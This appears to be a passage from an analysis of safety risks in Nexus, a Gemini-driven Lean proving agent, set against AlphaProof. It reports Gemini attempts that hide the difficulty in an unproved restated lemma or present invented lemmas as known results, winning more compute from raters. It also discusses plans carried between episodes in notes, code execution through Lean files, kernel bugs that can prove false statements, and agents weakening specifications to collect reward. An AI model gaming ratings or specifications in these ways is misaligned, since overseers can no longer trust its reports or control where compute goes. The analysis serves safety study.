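Nexus's weights are frozen, so practice on lemmas can't give it a new aim in the way that training on variants might. Episodes still affect one another through the agent's notes. In the basic version, Gemini ends an unfinished episode by writing what it has learned into the file as a comment, and the next episode starts from that file. People can read these comments, so they are easier to monitor than changes to AlphaProof's 3 billion parameters. But a comment can also carry a plan from one episode to the next.

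AlphaProof's training credits each tactic only with the current attempt's return. Nexus does not train Gemini during the run and only prompts it to "try to solve the problem in full, as if there is no next session". The prompt also includes an instruction to save findings and plans for the next session. The end of an episode therefore constrains Nexus much less than it constrains AlphaProof. If Gemini has any goals that extend beyond an episode, they come from its earlier training, and nothing in Nexus's design removes them.

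With ratings, an attempt can get more computing because it looks promising, a problem that was only hypothetical for AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated attempts on a sample of problems that Nexus failed to solve. Many of these attempts had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, and telling Gemini not to do this didn't stop it. Others relied on lemmas that Gemini had made up but described as known results.

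Both habits make an attempt look closer to finished than it is, and attempts with high ratings get more work. This can happen without any intention to mislead the raters. It also doesn't show that the raters preferred such attempts, because there is no count of how often the same faults appeared in attempts with low ratings. Lean kept the faulty attempts from passing as proofs, so the harm was wasted computing.

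### Planning inside a sandbox

On problem 125, Gemini showed a modest form of the instrumental reasoning that AlphaProof lacked. It judged why a lemma had failed, predicted that smaller ones would be easier, and split the lemma. An agent that chooses its own means could in principle also conclude that more computing would help, so the argument that AlphaProof never makes such a choice doesn't extend to Nexus. The remaining argument, about actions, still applies because splitting a lemma affects only a Lean file.

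That argument now depends more on isolation. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it, so an agent allowed to edit the file may also be able to run code. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran Lean in isolated containers for this reason. They also checked each finished proof with a separate tool that confirms the target is unchanged and the proof uses no forbidden axioms. Stoskopf mentions bugs in Lean's kernel, reported in July 2026, that such programs could use to prove a false statement. An agent that writes whole sections of a file has more ways to run into such a bug than a prover that proposes one tactic at a time.

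Letting an agent help write the statements to be proved is a larger change than any of these. AlphaProof could not make its problem easier, because people had fixed the statement. An agent that writes specifications can make the later proofs easier by weakening the specifications, for example by assuming that an attacker never sees a certain message. Lean would accept the resulting proofs. If a team of agents wrote the specifications and was also rewarded in training for completed proofs, writing weak specifications would be the easiest way to earn the reward. In AlphaProof Code, people guard against this by guiding and approving the specifications. A cap on computing would not replace that safeguard, since a weak specification takes less computing to prove.
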